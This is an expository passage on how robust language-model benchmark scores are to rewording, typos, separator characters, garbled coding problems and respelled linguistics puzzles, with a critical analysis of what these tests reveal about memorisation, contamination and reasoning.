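### Hard questions and unstable answers

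To measure instability on individual questions, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. One part arises because some questions are harder than others, and the other because the same question is right in some versions and wrong in others. Let pᵢ be the share of versions in which the model gets question i right, p̄ the average of these shares and n the number of questions. Then

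p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left side is the total variance of the ones and zeros in the results table. The first term on the right is the question part, which is large when some questions are always answered correctly and others always incorrectly. The second term is the prompt part, which is zero if no question's answer changes between correct and incorrect. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

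In the small table from the first section, the five questions have shares of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.55. The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The squared distances from 0.55 add up to 0.675, and dividing by five gives a question part of 0.135. The three unstable questions each contribute 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which adds up to 0.5625, and dividing by five gives a prompt part of 0.1125. The brittleness score is 0.1125 / 0.2475, or about 45%.

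In Brittlebench, the brittleness score was around half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model can have a score that high even if few of its answers change. For example, a model that gets 96 of 100 questions right in every version, and the other four right in half of the versions, has a brittleness score of 51%. A second model with the same four unstable questions, but with 48 always right and 48 always wrong, has a brittleness score of 4%. The first model's score is higher only because the questions differ less in difficulty for it.

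Romanou and colleagues use this effect to explain why the prompt part made up more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models are now so good at these benchmarks that most of the remaining variation comes from robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is still hard for several of the models tested. Guessing would also produce a high brittleness score. If a model guessed independently on each of 16 versions of every question, its expected score would be about 94%, even though the wording had no effect.

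Brittlebench runs each prompt only once, so it cannot separate the effect of changing a prompt from chance. Repeated runs could, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a formula with separate terms for repeated runs and prompt versions, but the formula only applies when every version keeps the benchmark's own text unchanged, which rules out typos inside a question. The Brittlebench score also weights garbled questions and fluent paraphrases equally, so adding harsher changes to the collection would raise every model's score.

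### Paraphrases, question by question

Paraphrases hardly changed the average scores in Brittlebench, but a model's answer to a particular question may still depend on the wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard and reworded each problem in about 20 ways. They tested eight open-weight models, always taking the most probable next token. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

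The contrast with Brittlebench is smaller than it looks, because requiring a model to answer every version correctly is a strict test. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of making a correct answer wrong, only 36% of correct answers would stay correct across all 20. Average accuracy would fall much less, since some rewordings also turn wrong answers into right ones.

Thakur and colleagues also made changes more drastic than ordinary paraphrase. Extra whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, the lowest rate of any change, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions had the highest rate, 48.9%. In their example, a problem gives the thickness of books on a shelf and asks for the total. After the rewording, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The part of the reworded problem that the paper prints contains no measurements, so the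 reply may have been correct. Only a language model checked that each version kept its answer, and the list of changes includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", so damaged questions may account for some of the 38.2% figure.

### One character between examples

Changing the text around a question can affect accuracy as much as an error in the question itself. Su and colleagues varied the character between worked examples and tested MMLU and two other benchmarks. The table gives the range of accuracy across the 30 characters, in percentage points.

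| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC-Challenge scores barely moved for two of the models, while the largest model had the widest range in the table, on CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge). The scoring rule may have inflated these ranges, as with the layouts in the previous section.

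A few characters also account for much of the variation. GPT-4o scored 33% on MMLU when question marks separated the examples, 49% with a colon, and between 61% and 79% with each of the other 28 characters. Without the question mark, Gemma's range on CommonsenseQA would fall from 16.4 points to 2.4. People are unlikely to separate examples with question marks. They usually use line breaks, which were among the best separators for most models.

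Su and colleagues claim that the choice of separator character can put any model in first place. In their MMLU results for the three smaller models, this is true only if each model can be given a different separator. When all three used the same one, Qwen and Gemma changed places depending on the character, but Llama-3.1-8B never came first.

Naming the separating character in the prompt raised scores but did not reliably make them more consistent across separators. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its range widened from 29 to 46 points. Accuracy rose from 25% to 74% with percent signs, but only from 24% to 28% with underscores.

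## Programming problems garbled beyond human reading

The typos in Brittlebench left most questions readable. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2025) damaged prompts until people could no longer understand them, but language models still solved some of the tasks. The researchers concluded that the models were recalling problems from their training data, and proposed using this effect to detect contamination.

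The experiment used three sets of 20 problems. Two sets came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise short coding problems. The old set, from about 2015, was the first 20 problems in a public LeetCode dataset. The new set was the 20 latest problems on the site, all published in March 2025, after the release of every model tested. The third set came from MATH, the 2021 collection of competition problems.

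The team damaged each problem in three ways, at ten levels up to 1.0. They simulated typing errors, deleted random words, or cut off the end of the text. Five models then tried to solve every version: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. A coding answer counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's test cases. Problems usually had only two or three test cases, so a few faulty programs may have passed.

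One damaged problem begins `hJFFm two a8Gh4E se5Zuz GIJe! and mj<Cq of q&Xs m and n`. Several models recognised it as "median of two sorted arrays", a famous LeetCode problem that asks for the middle value of two sorted lists combined. The typos had destroyed the words "sorted", "arrays" and "median" but left the required running time, O(log (m + n)), so the number of steps may grow only with the logarithm of the lists' combined length. Few problems about two lists have that requirement, so a programmer who knew the site well might also have recognised this one.

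### How fast performance fell

The table gives results averaged over the five models and the three kinds of damage.

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undamaged problems | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Damage level at which half of the accuracy was lost | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |
| Damage level at which all of it was lost | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average share of accuracy kept, over all levels | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

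At level 0.3, the models had lost 5% of their original accuracy on the old LeetCode problems and 49% on the new ones. Above level 0.7, they solved no new problems in 900 attempts but solved old ones 122 times (13.6% of attempts). The figure of 1.00 for the old LeetCode and MATH problems is just the top of the scale, because the models' accuracy on them had not fallen to zero even at that level.

Four researchers with strong coding and maths skills looked at random examples and estimated what share they could understand. None of them thought they could solve any LeetCode problem above level 0.5 or any MATH problem above level 0.4. They did not try to solve the problems, so these limits are opinions about difficulty. People who had memorised LeetCode problems might have done better.

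The 900 attempts come from only 20 problems, each damaged in three ways at three levels and given to five models. That gives 45 attempts per problem, so as few as three old problems could account for all 122 successes. The margins of error in the table treat the attempts as random trials on a fixed set of problems, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different 20 problems.

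The contrast between old and new LeetCode problems appeared in all five models. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost half its accuracy at 0.79 on old problems and 0.46 on new ones, and GPT-4o-mini lost half at 0.57 and 0.26. The margins of error for old and new problems overlap only for Claude, because its margin on the new problems was 0.26 either way.

### Answering the famous problem instead

Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour **eager pattern matching**. A model picks up superficial signs of a familiar problem and answers that problem, so its answer is correct if the prompt asks for that problem and wrong if it asks for a different one.

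The clearest example among the old problems is a prompt cut off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ", which all five models solved. The original problem asks for a program that reverses the digits of a number, but the remaining text doesn't mention reversing or digits. Many programming tasks involve 32-bit integers, so the models must have filled in the instruction, most likely from memory of the LeetCode problem.

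To test whether the same habit causes errors, the team wrote a problem resembling the median problem. It gives two lists, does not say they are sorted, and asks for "the medians of the two arrays", meaning one for each list. Although the text was not garbled, all five models wrote code for the single median of two sorted lists. However, the prompt as printed breaks off partway through its sentence about running time, so the models may have taken it for a faulty copy of the well-known problem.

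A second lookalike describes one list made by joining two sorted lists, and asks which of the two was longer. All five models solved it when the text was clean. After the team garbled it, three answered the median problem instead and two wrote unrelated programs. Sendyka and colleagues say this disproves the idea that models solve garbled problems mostly by correcting errors. They mention similar outcomes on other questions but give no figures, so the published evidence is two lookalikes, only one of which misled the models when its text was intact.

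*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) provides better evidence for this kind of error. It covers 11 models and 25 classic puzzles, with 149 variants that look like the originals but have different answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often giving the standard solution even though it no longer applied. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. The variants were readable, so damaged text cannot explain the errors.

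Recall and error correction may also be harder to separate than the Cambridge team's argument assumes. An ideal reader of a damaged text d would judge how likely each possible original q is by the rule

P(q | d) ∝ P(d | q) × P(q).

The first factor on the right is how well the damaged text fits that original, and the second is how common the original is. If the damage is light, only one original fits and the reader restores it even if it is unusual, but if the damage is heavy, many fit about equally well and the reader picks the most common. Such a reader would correct errors well up to a point and then start giving the famous answer. The result on the garbled lookalike is therefore compatible with good error correction on text too damaged to identify the original. The paper's appendix does not say how heavily the team damaged the lookalike.

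### What can be restored from damaged text

Some of the damaged problems contained more information than Sendyka and colleagues allow. They print five examples that models solved and describe all of them as lacking the information needed for a legitimate solution. In one MATH example, typos had turned the typesetting command for a square root into strings such as "Xqrh" and "QqTt". All the numbers, brackets and signs survived, including a 3 that marks a cube root. Anyone who knows the typesetting language can restore the equation:

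√(1 + √(2 + √x)) = ∛(1 + √x).

DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the correct solution, x = 49, which makes both sides equal 2. They could have reached it by repairing the text and solving the equation. Another MATH example stops after "Is" and the formula for a function, f(x) = 3^(x² − 3). Gemini answered "even", which is correct because x and −x give the same value. A maths student could guess that the missing words asked whether the function is even.

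Repairs like these rely on the same redundancy that lets readers correct ordinary typos. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured one form of this redundancy, using English words whose inner letters are shuffled while the first and last stay in place. Shuffling destroys information only if it makes two words indistinguishable, as it does with "form" and "from". This was true of 0.12% of the distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts (1,372 of about 1.1 million).

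Context can usually settle the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in its sentence and had BERT, an older and much smaller language model, pick the candidate that fitted better. BERT chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.6 million cases. It was right in 97.0% of cases when the ambiguity came from ignoring the order of all the letters, which also confuses common words such as "who" and "how". It did worse when both words fitted similar contexts, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was right.

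BERT received the rest of each sentence clean, so these figures would probably be lower for fully scrambled text. Sperduti and Moreo did not test recent models, though they cite a 2023 experiment by Cao, Kojima and colleagues in which GPT-4 coped well with heavily scrambled text. Shuffling is also mild compared with the Cambridge damage because it keeps every letter, whereas the Cambridge typos replaced letters with wrong ones and the other two methods removed text.

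When words are deleted at random, a key term is more likely to survive if the problem repeats it. If a program deletes each word with a probability of 0.7, a term that appears once survives 30% of the time. If the term appears four times, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. LeetCode problems in the experiment were four to six times as long as MATH problems, and Sendyka and colleagues suggest that this is why MATH scores fell fastest at first.

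Truncation is a better test of recall, because the model has to predict or remember what was cut from the instruction. The averages in the table combine truncation, which may remove the task completely, with typos, which often leave it recoverable. Obfuscation can also block recall while keeping the task solvable, as in language puzzles rewritten in an unfamiliar spelling.

### Slow decay as a sign of contamination

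A model may need only a few words to recall a problem it has seen, so its accuracy should fall sooner on unseen problems. In the proposed contamination test, researchers would damage a benchmark in steps, find the level of damage at which the model loses half its accuracy, and compare it with the level for similar problems that the model cannot have seen. A much higher level for the benchmark would point to contamination.

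However, the new LeetCode problems were also harder for the models. With undamaged text, the models solved 61% of the old problems but only 33% of the new ones, or six or seven new problems per model. The decay on new problems therefore reflects the loss of a small number of correct answers. Lower starting accuracy alone doesn't explain why the models solved no new problems above level 0.7. If they had kept the same share of their original accuracy as on the old problems, they would have solved about 65 of the 900. But harder problems may also depend on more details, so that losing any one makes a correct answer impossible. Some old problems ask for something simple, such as reversing a number, which a model might guess without having seen the problem.

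The results on MATH are awkward for the proposed test. MATH is older than all five models and very widely used, so the models had probably seen at least some of it. Yet their accuracy fell by half at level 0.19, sooner than on the new LeetCode problems, which by the test's measure would suggest they had not seen it. The models also solved MATH problems at the highest damage levels, which Sendyka and colleagues take as a sign of recall. The researchers acknowledge that three sets of problems are too few to rule out other explanations for the differences in decay.

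In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on coding tasks with one requirement removed. Accuracy fell by 8 to 15 percentage points on HumanEval but by no more than 4 on the newer LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench problems include sample inputs and outputs, from which a model can often work out the missing requirement. HumanEval scores were also higher to begin with, so they could fall further.

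A test based on decay alone would have cast suspicion on the wrong benchmark, since HumanEval is the one with known contamination risks. Akli and colleagues add that memorised solutions may have reduced the drops on HumanEval. The Cambridge prompts seem to have lacked sample inputs and outputs, because the team set them aside as test cases, but other differences in redundancy could have a similar effect.

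*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule. It assumes that performance drops suddenly after small changes if a model has memorised the material, and declines gradually if the model has learned a general skill. Djiré and colleagues made slight changes of increasing strength to the prompts in 19 coding benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in performance from one level to the next. On CVEFixes, a set of security bugs that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data, the drops were below 0.1 for all eight models. They take this stability as a sign of generalisation, whereas under the Cambridge rule it would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

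StarCoder's training data included the coding benchmark APPS, and Djiré and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity on APPS reached 0.8, among the highest scores in their study. This result fits the rule of sudden failure but supports it only weakly, because they accept that a model can also be sensitive if it never learned the skill properly.

The two rules may describe different kinds of memory. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes reciting a stored text almost word for word from retrieving a known algorithm and writing it out anew. Recitation should fail when the expected wording is missing, but retrieval needs only enough clues to identify the algorithm, so it can survive much heavier damage. Djiré and colleagues illustrate their rule with GPT-4o completing a Shakespeare poem, which is recitation, while the Cambridge models were writing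 programs for well-known tasks. Both patterns could also occur in a single benchmark, since MATH scores fell steeply at first but some correct answers persisted to the end of the scale.

### Asking for the missing text

A more direct test is whether a model can complete a truncated problem word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

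In one example, the prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about which powers 2²⁴ is equal to, and solved it correctly. Llama produced a different question, about divisors. Both models received the same words, so the problem's length or difficulty cannot explain why only Qwen restored the question. The Cambridge comparison, by contrast, used different problems for the contaminated and clean sets.

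A model can exactly complete a problem it did not see in training if too little text is missing. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on problems from AIME 2026, a maths contest held after all seven were trained. The models reproduced the ending exactly in 6.2% of cases when the prompt contained 80% of the problem, but never when it contained 40% or 60%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can predict from the contest's usual style. Light truncation in the Cambridge experiment could likewise have removed only words that were easy to predict.

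Finding no sign of memorization is not conclusive either. Anand tested two models developed from Qwen2.5-Math, the family with the high completion rates, and found that they recalled almost nothing from MATH-500 that models from other families did not also recall. The further training may have removed the exact wording while keeping some of the benefit of having seen the problems. Anand recommends comparing several model families on the same problems and including recent problems written in the same style. Comparing families would be difficult for famous LeetCode problems, since every major model has probably seen them.

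### Recall in models from late 2025

No one seems to have directly repeated the Cambridge experiment on models released in 2026. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that newer models can recall tasks from very small clues. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to test what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 produced the fix from the ID and part of one sentence.

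GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The setting appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly which software version had introduced it. As with the truncated integer problem, the model used information that was not in the prompt.

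The audit was a search for the worst cases. GPT-5 had the correct solutions and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and OpenAI published selected successes. The audit therefore doesn't show how often these models would recall a solution from an ordinary damaged prompt, or how their accuracy would fall as the damage increased.

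## Language puzzles rewritten in an unfamiliar spelling

The garbling in the Cambridge experiment hid familiar problems, but it also destroyed information needed to solve them. Puzzles about foreign languages allow a cleaner test, because respelling the words can hide the language and leave the puzzle intact. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems came from *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that used their ordinary spelling.

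### A puzzle and its new spelling

A Linguistics Olympiad puzzle gives some words or sentences in a language the solver probably doesn't know, with English translations, and asks for translations of new ones. The solver compares the examples, finds recurring parts, works out the rules and applies them. The puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it, so contestants need no training in linguistics.

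One puzzle is about Turkish, which has an ending that means "without", like the English "-less". The ending has four forms, and the correct one depends on the last vowel before it. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *LingOly*, a ready-made program for running the benchmark, includes a rewritten version of this puzzle. The table shows some of the rewritten words beside the Turkish originals.

| Last vowel of the stem | Turkish ending | Turkish word | Rewritten word | Meaning |
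|---|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | isimsiz | ıpırpıb | nameless |
| ö or ü | -süz | sütsüz | pıspıb | lacking milk |
| o or u | -suz | sonsuz | pölpüb | endless |
| a or ı | -sız | parasız | semepib | cashless |

The puzzle also gives "zın" as the word for "language", and the task is to find the word for "mute". The last vowel of "zın" is the dotless ı, as in "ıpırpıb", so the answer is "zınpıb". A model trained on Turkish could give the original answer, "dilsiz", without the examples, but it would have to work out "zınpıb" from them.

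The new spelling has to keep the vowels in their pairs, because the Turkish rule follows pronunciation. Speakers make the two vowels of each pair, such as e and i, with the same lip shape and in the same part of the mouth. The puzzle describes these sounds, so a solver can see why one vowel requires another. If a became e but ı became o, that connection would disappear, and the puzzle would be much harder or even impossible. Khouja and colleagues therefore rearrange the four pairs without splitting them. This allows 24 arrangements, including the original, compared with 40,320 if the eight vowels could be rearranged freely.

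A permutation gives each letter a different replacement, but in the table's rewritten version both i and ü became ı, so two of the four endings are now identical ("-pıb"). This looks like a mistake in generating the text. The puzzle is still solvable, and it's unclear whether other versions have the same fault.

Experts wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle. In a puzzle about Somali verbs, where t changes to d after certain throat consonants, the rules allowed those consonants to swap only with one another and left t and d unchanged. Some words kept their spelling because solvers might use them as a starting point. For example, many contestants began a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, by guessing that "bòkòsè" came from the English "box". The names of people and gods also stayed the same, but "Language X" replaced the name of the language.

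Two team members with Olympiad experience checked the results. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad, who had no other part in the project, then audited a sample and found that the same reasoning solved each problem. The change preserves meaning under the definition in the first section, even though the correct answer is spelled differently.

### What the new spelling cost

The original problems contain 1,005 sub-questions. With up to six new spellings for each problem, the full benchmark has 6,995. An answer earns a point only if it matches the expected one exactly. Partial credit would reward models for copying, since many answers differ from a word in the puzzle by only a few letters. In a puzzle about Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote "kahmana" instead of "kahmanama", getting most of the letters right but the grammar wrong.

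Khouja and colleagues tested fifteen models and model settings, the newest from September 2025. The best scores were about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the rewritten ones. GPT-5 had the top score after rewriting, with 0.81 on the easiest level of problems and about 0.31 on the hardest.

Reasoning models did better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the rewritten problems when it reasoned before answering and 0.30 when it didn't. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 with high reasoning effort and 0.13 with low. At low effort, o3-mini gave no answer to 1,208 of the 6,995 sub-questions, mostly because it reached its token limit, but leaving these out did not change its rank.

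The size of the drop seems fairly reproducible. In June 2025, Inspect Evals reran the test on GPT-4o and got 0.358 on the original problems and 0.196 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.314 and 0.156 on the project's leaderboard. Both scores were about four points higher in the rerun, but the gap was about 16 points each time.

To see how consistent the models were, Khouja and colleagues also calculated a form of worst-case accuracy, which scores each question by the spelling the model handled worst. GPT-5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.29 on this measure, but the model still ranked first.

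All the rewritten versions look equally foreign, so knowledge of the real language can't explain why a model solves one and fails another. Chance can explain part of the difference, as it can with any worst-case score. The paper doesn't report repeated runs of the same version, which would separate chance from a real effect of spelling. Some rewritten versions raised the score on a few problems, including one about Navajo.

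### Knowing the language and remembering the puzzle

Khouja and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can avoid the intended reasoning. It can rely on knowledge, meaning general information about a language, such as how to translate Welsh, or on memorisation, meaning it has seen the particular puzzle and its answers in training. The new spelling blocks both. The subtitle of *LingOly-TOO* (2025) changed from "memorisation" in the first version to "knowledge" in the final one, and most of the later evidence points to knowledge.

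Scores fell most for well-documented languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop across the new spellings was 0.59 on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and 0.57 on an Italian one. Models must therefore have averaged at least 0.59 on the original Japanese and Finnish problems, which is as high as the best models' average for the whole benchmark.

On the two hardest levels, respelling lowered scores significantly more for problems in languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues suggest that models guess when they cannot work out a hard puzzle, and that they guess better in languages they have seen a lot of. However, the number of speakers is a crude measure of how much of a language a model has seen. Somali has about 24 million speakers and Finnish about five million, but far more Finnish text is available online.

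Memorisation could still explain large losses on Japanese if the Japanese puzzles were the most widely copied. To test this, the team obtained five problems from the 2025 Olympiad before they appeared online.

| Model | Original spelling | New spelling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
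| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Every model still did worse with the new spelling, although none could have memorised the answers. This makes it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole gap on the older problems, though it may have contributed. The sizes of the drops are very uncertain because the test used only five problems.

In a further test, the team removed the examples from the prompt, so that reasoning alone could not solve the puzzle. GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling and 2% in the new spellings. Some of its correct answers were plain translations, such as "Aeth meddyg i Gymru" for "A doctor went to Wales" in Welsh. When the team excluded answers that are easy to guess (single characters, digits and yes-or-no replies), GPT-4o scored 7% in the original spelling and 1% in the new ones.

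### How people coped with the same change

An unfamiliar spelling might make a puzzle harder even for people who don't know the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 172 people who all had a degree and knew only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes to work on one of six easy problems, either in the original spelling or in a new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one.

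On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 0.45 to 0.37, which the paper reports as a drop of 8.6%, evidently meaning percentage points. Reasoning models lost around 5.8 points and people lost 5.7, which suggests that some of the loss has nothing to do with knowing the language. But people started from a much lower score and lost about a quarter of it, while the models' average fell by about a fifth.

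An appendix to the paper gives different averages for the models, 28% before the change and 15% after it. Khouja and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The appendix averages are much lower, so they may predate the addition of stronger models. The appendix also breaks the results down by problem.

| Language | People: original → new (%) | Change | Models: original → new (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
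| Warlpiri | 40 → 45 | +5 | 47 → 28 | −19 |
| Umbrian | 19 → 12 | −7 | 30 → 19 | −11 |
| Kabyle | 28 → 12 | −16 | 24 → 20 | −4 |
| Tariana | 7 → 0 | −7 | 14 → 4 | −10 |
| Ligurian | 23 → 25 | +2 | 45 → 17 | −28 |
| Amele | 15 → 3 | −12 | 8 → 3 | −5 |

People and models lost points on different problems. Models lost most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, where people did slightly better with the new spelling, and least on Kabyle and Amele, where people lost most. The rank correlation between the two sets of changes is −0.94. If the new spelling had caused the same difficulty for both, the correlation should have been positive.

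The breakdown is too noisy to show that the causes are opposite. Each human figure comes from only 13 to 15 people, and the models started with higher scores on Ligurian and Warlpiri, so they had more points to lose there. Many participants were also guessing, and on Ligurian people scored below the 29% that random answers would earn. Still, similar average losses are weak evidence that people and models struggled for the same reason.

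The drop in human performance is only just distinguishable from chance. One test gave a p-value of 0.041, and a regression that allowed for differences between the problems gave 0.059. Participants may have put in less effort when the text looked stranger, since they tended to spend less time on it. Knowing English may also have helped them with some of the original problems. The Umbrian problem, for example, included Latin words such as "populum" and "urbs", which resemble "population" and "urban".

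### Unfamiliar spelling and tokens

A new spelling also breaks familiar words into unusual tokens, which could lower scores by itself. Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation on one model, Cohere's Aya-23-35B, chosen because it was designed for many languages. They either put dashes between the letters of the foreign words or gave the model each letter as a separate token.

| Aya-23-35B | Usual tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
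|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| New spelling | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Neither method helped, and the team concluded that tokenisation alone does not explain the gap. The evidence for this is thin, partly because Aya solved fewer than one in ten sub-questions even under the best conditions, which left little room to see an effect. Single letters are also an unusual input for such a model, and Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text this way lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks too. The test therefore replaced one unfamiliar set of tokens with another, and can't show how well the model would do with familiar ones.

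The dashes also nearly closed the gap between the original and new spellings, from 0.037 to 0.006. One possible reason is that the model's knowledge of a language is tied to that language's usual tokens. Breaking up those tokens would then remove much of the original spelling's advantage, which the rewritten words mostly lacked already. If so, the effects of tokenisation are hard to separate from those of knowing the language.

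### What the gap measures

Khouja and colleagues treat the score on rewritten problems as the better estimate of reasoning, and believe that shortcuts inflate the higher score on the originals. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether a model can work out rules from examples, since a contestant who already spoke the language would have an unfair advantage in the Olympiad as well.

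The gap between a model's scores in the two spellings is a poor measure of how badly it reasons. On the project's leaderboard, GPT-4o lost 16 points from the change of spelling, while the much smaller Phi-4 lost 7, falling from 0.181 to 0.110. Phi-4 was worse at the puzzles in either spelling, so its score had less room to fall. The gap would be zero both for a model that solved every puzzle in both spellings and for one that solved none.

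The gap mostly measures how much a model gained from familiar text. Some of that gain is knowledge users want. Someone who asks for a Finnish translation is better off if the model knows Finnish than if it deduces the grammar from a dozen examples, so a large loss on rewritten Finnish isn't a defect in a translator. But the loss matters if people take a high score on the original puzzles as a sign that the model could handle a language it has never seen.

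Evidence of weak reasoning has to come from the rewritten problems. Low scores on the hardest ones are one sign, since the prompts contained everything needed to solve them. Khouja and colleagues also read some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning. The model sometimes correctly identified prefixes and their meanings in every spelling, but more often it repeated an analysis or reached different conclusions about the same text.

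A small experiment suggests that finding the rules is part of the difficulty. When the team added expert-written solution steps to two rewritten problems, the average score of four models rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Both problems had short solutions, and the models already did well on them.

### Puzzles and models from 2026

Models from 2026 seem to have no published scores on the rewritten problems. The project's leaderboard, *lingoly-too* (Khouja), had gone five months without new scores by August 2025, and the newest model in the final paper came out in September 2025. Two studies from August 2026 tested later models, but on puzzles in their original spelling.

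In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested language models on 53 UK Olympiad puzzles from 2010 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73%, GPT-5.4 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 31%, counting an unanswered puzzle as zero. The human average, from the contest's published results, was 48%. They then deleted from each puzzle the example whose loss would affect the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, two questions depended on the only example containing "hoti", meaning "is".

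The models rarely declined to answer, even though they were instructed to do so if information was missing. Gemini also acted as a judge, with access to the answers, of whether a deletion made a puzzle unsolvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well after a deletion it had judged to do so as it had before. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova mention memory of the published puzzles and knowledge of the languages as possible reasons.

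Most of these cases provide little evidence about either, because the score stayed the same in 14 of the 21. A deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and if the model had already got those wrong, losing the example would not lower its score. The method also treats a word as lost if that exact form appears nowhere else, although a solver may be able to rebuild it from parts of other words. In the other seven cases the score rose, which could be partly due to random variation, as each model attempted each version only once.

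The other study, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), avoided memorised puzzles by testing models on the five individual problems from that summer's International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organisers kept private until the contest. Members of the official jury marked the models' answers and explanations by the same rules as for students. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among the contestants, and Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 60.5, enough for silver. GPT-5's score of 0.31 on the hardest rewritten UK problems therefore probably understates what the best models can now do, though the two tests differ in their puzzles and marking.

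Sánchez and colleagues also examined whether knowing the languages had helped the models. In a multiple-choice test, nine large models picked out real words from the puzzle languages 38% to 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 53% on this test but had the highest score on the puzzles. The team then removed each language's name and background from the puzzles. Claude's score on an automatic measure fell by 3.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5.6, while two of the seven models tested improved.

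They conclude that prior knowledge did not significantly help. But the 95% interval for Claude runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, so it includes losses as large as the 11 points that separated the best scores in LINGOLY-TOO. Removing the language's name is also a weaker control than changing the spelling, because a model can still recognize the language from its words. Scores did fall clearly on one of the five languages, Yélî Dnye from Papua New Guinea, by an average of 5.8 points across the seven models. Yélî Dnye is one of the two languages in the set with the most detailed English Wikipedia articles.

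## Competition mathematics in reversible encodings

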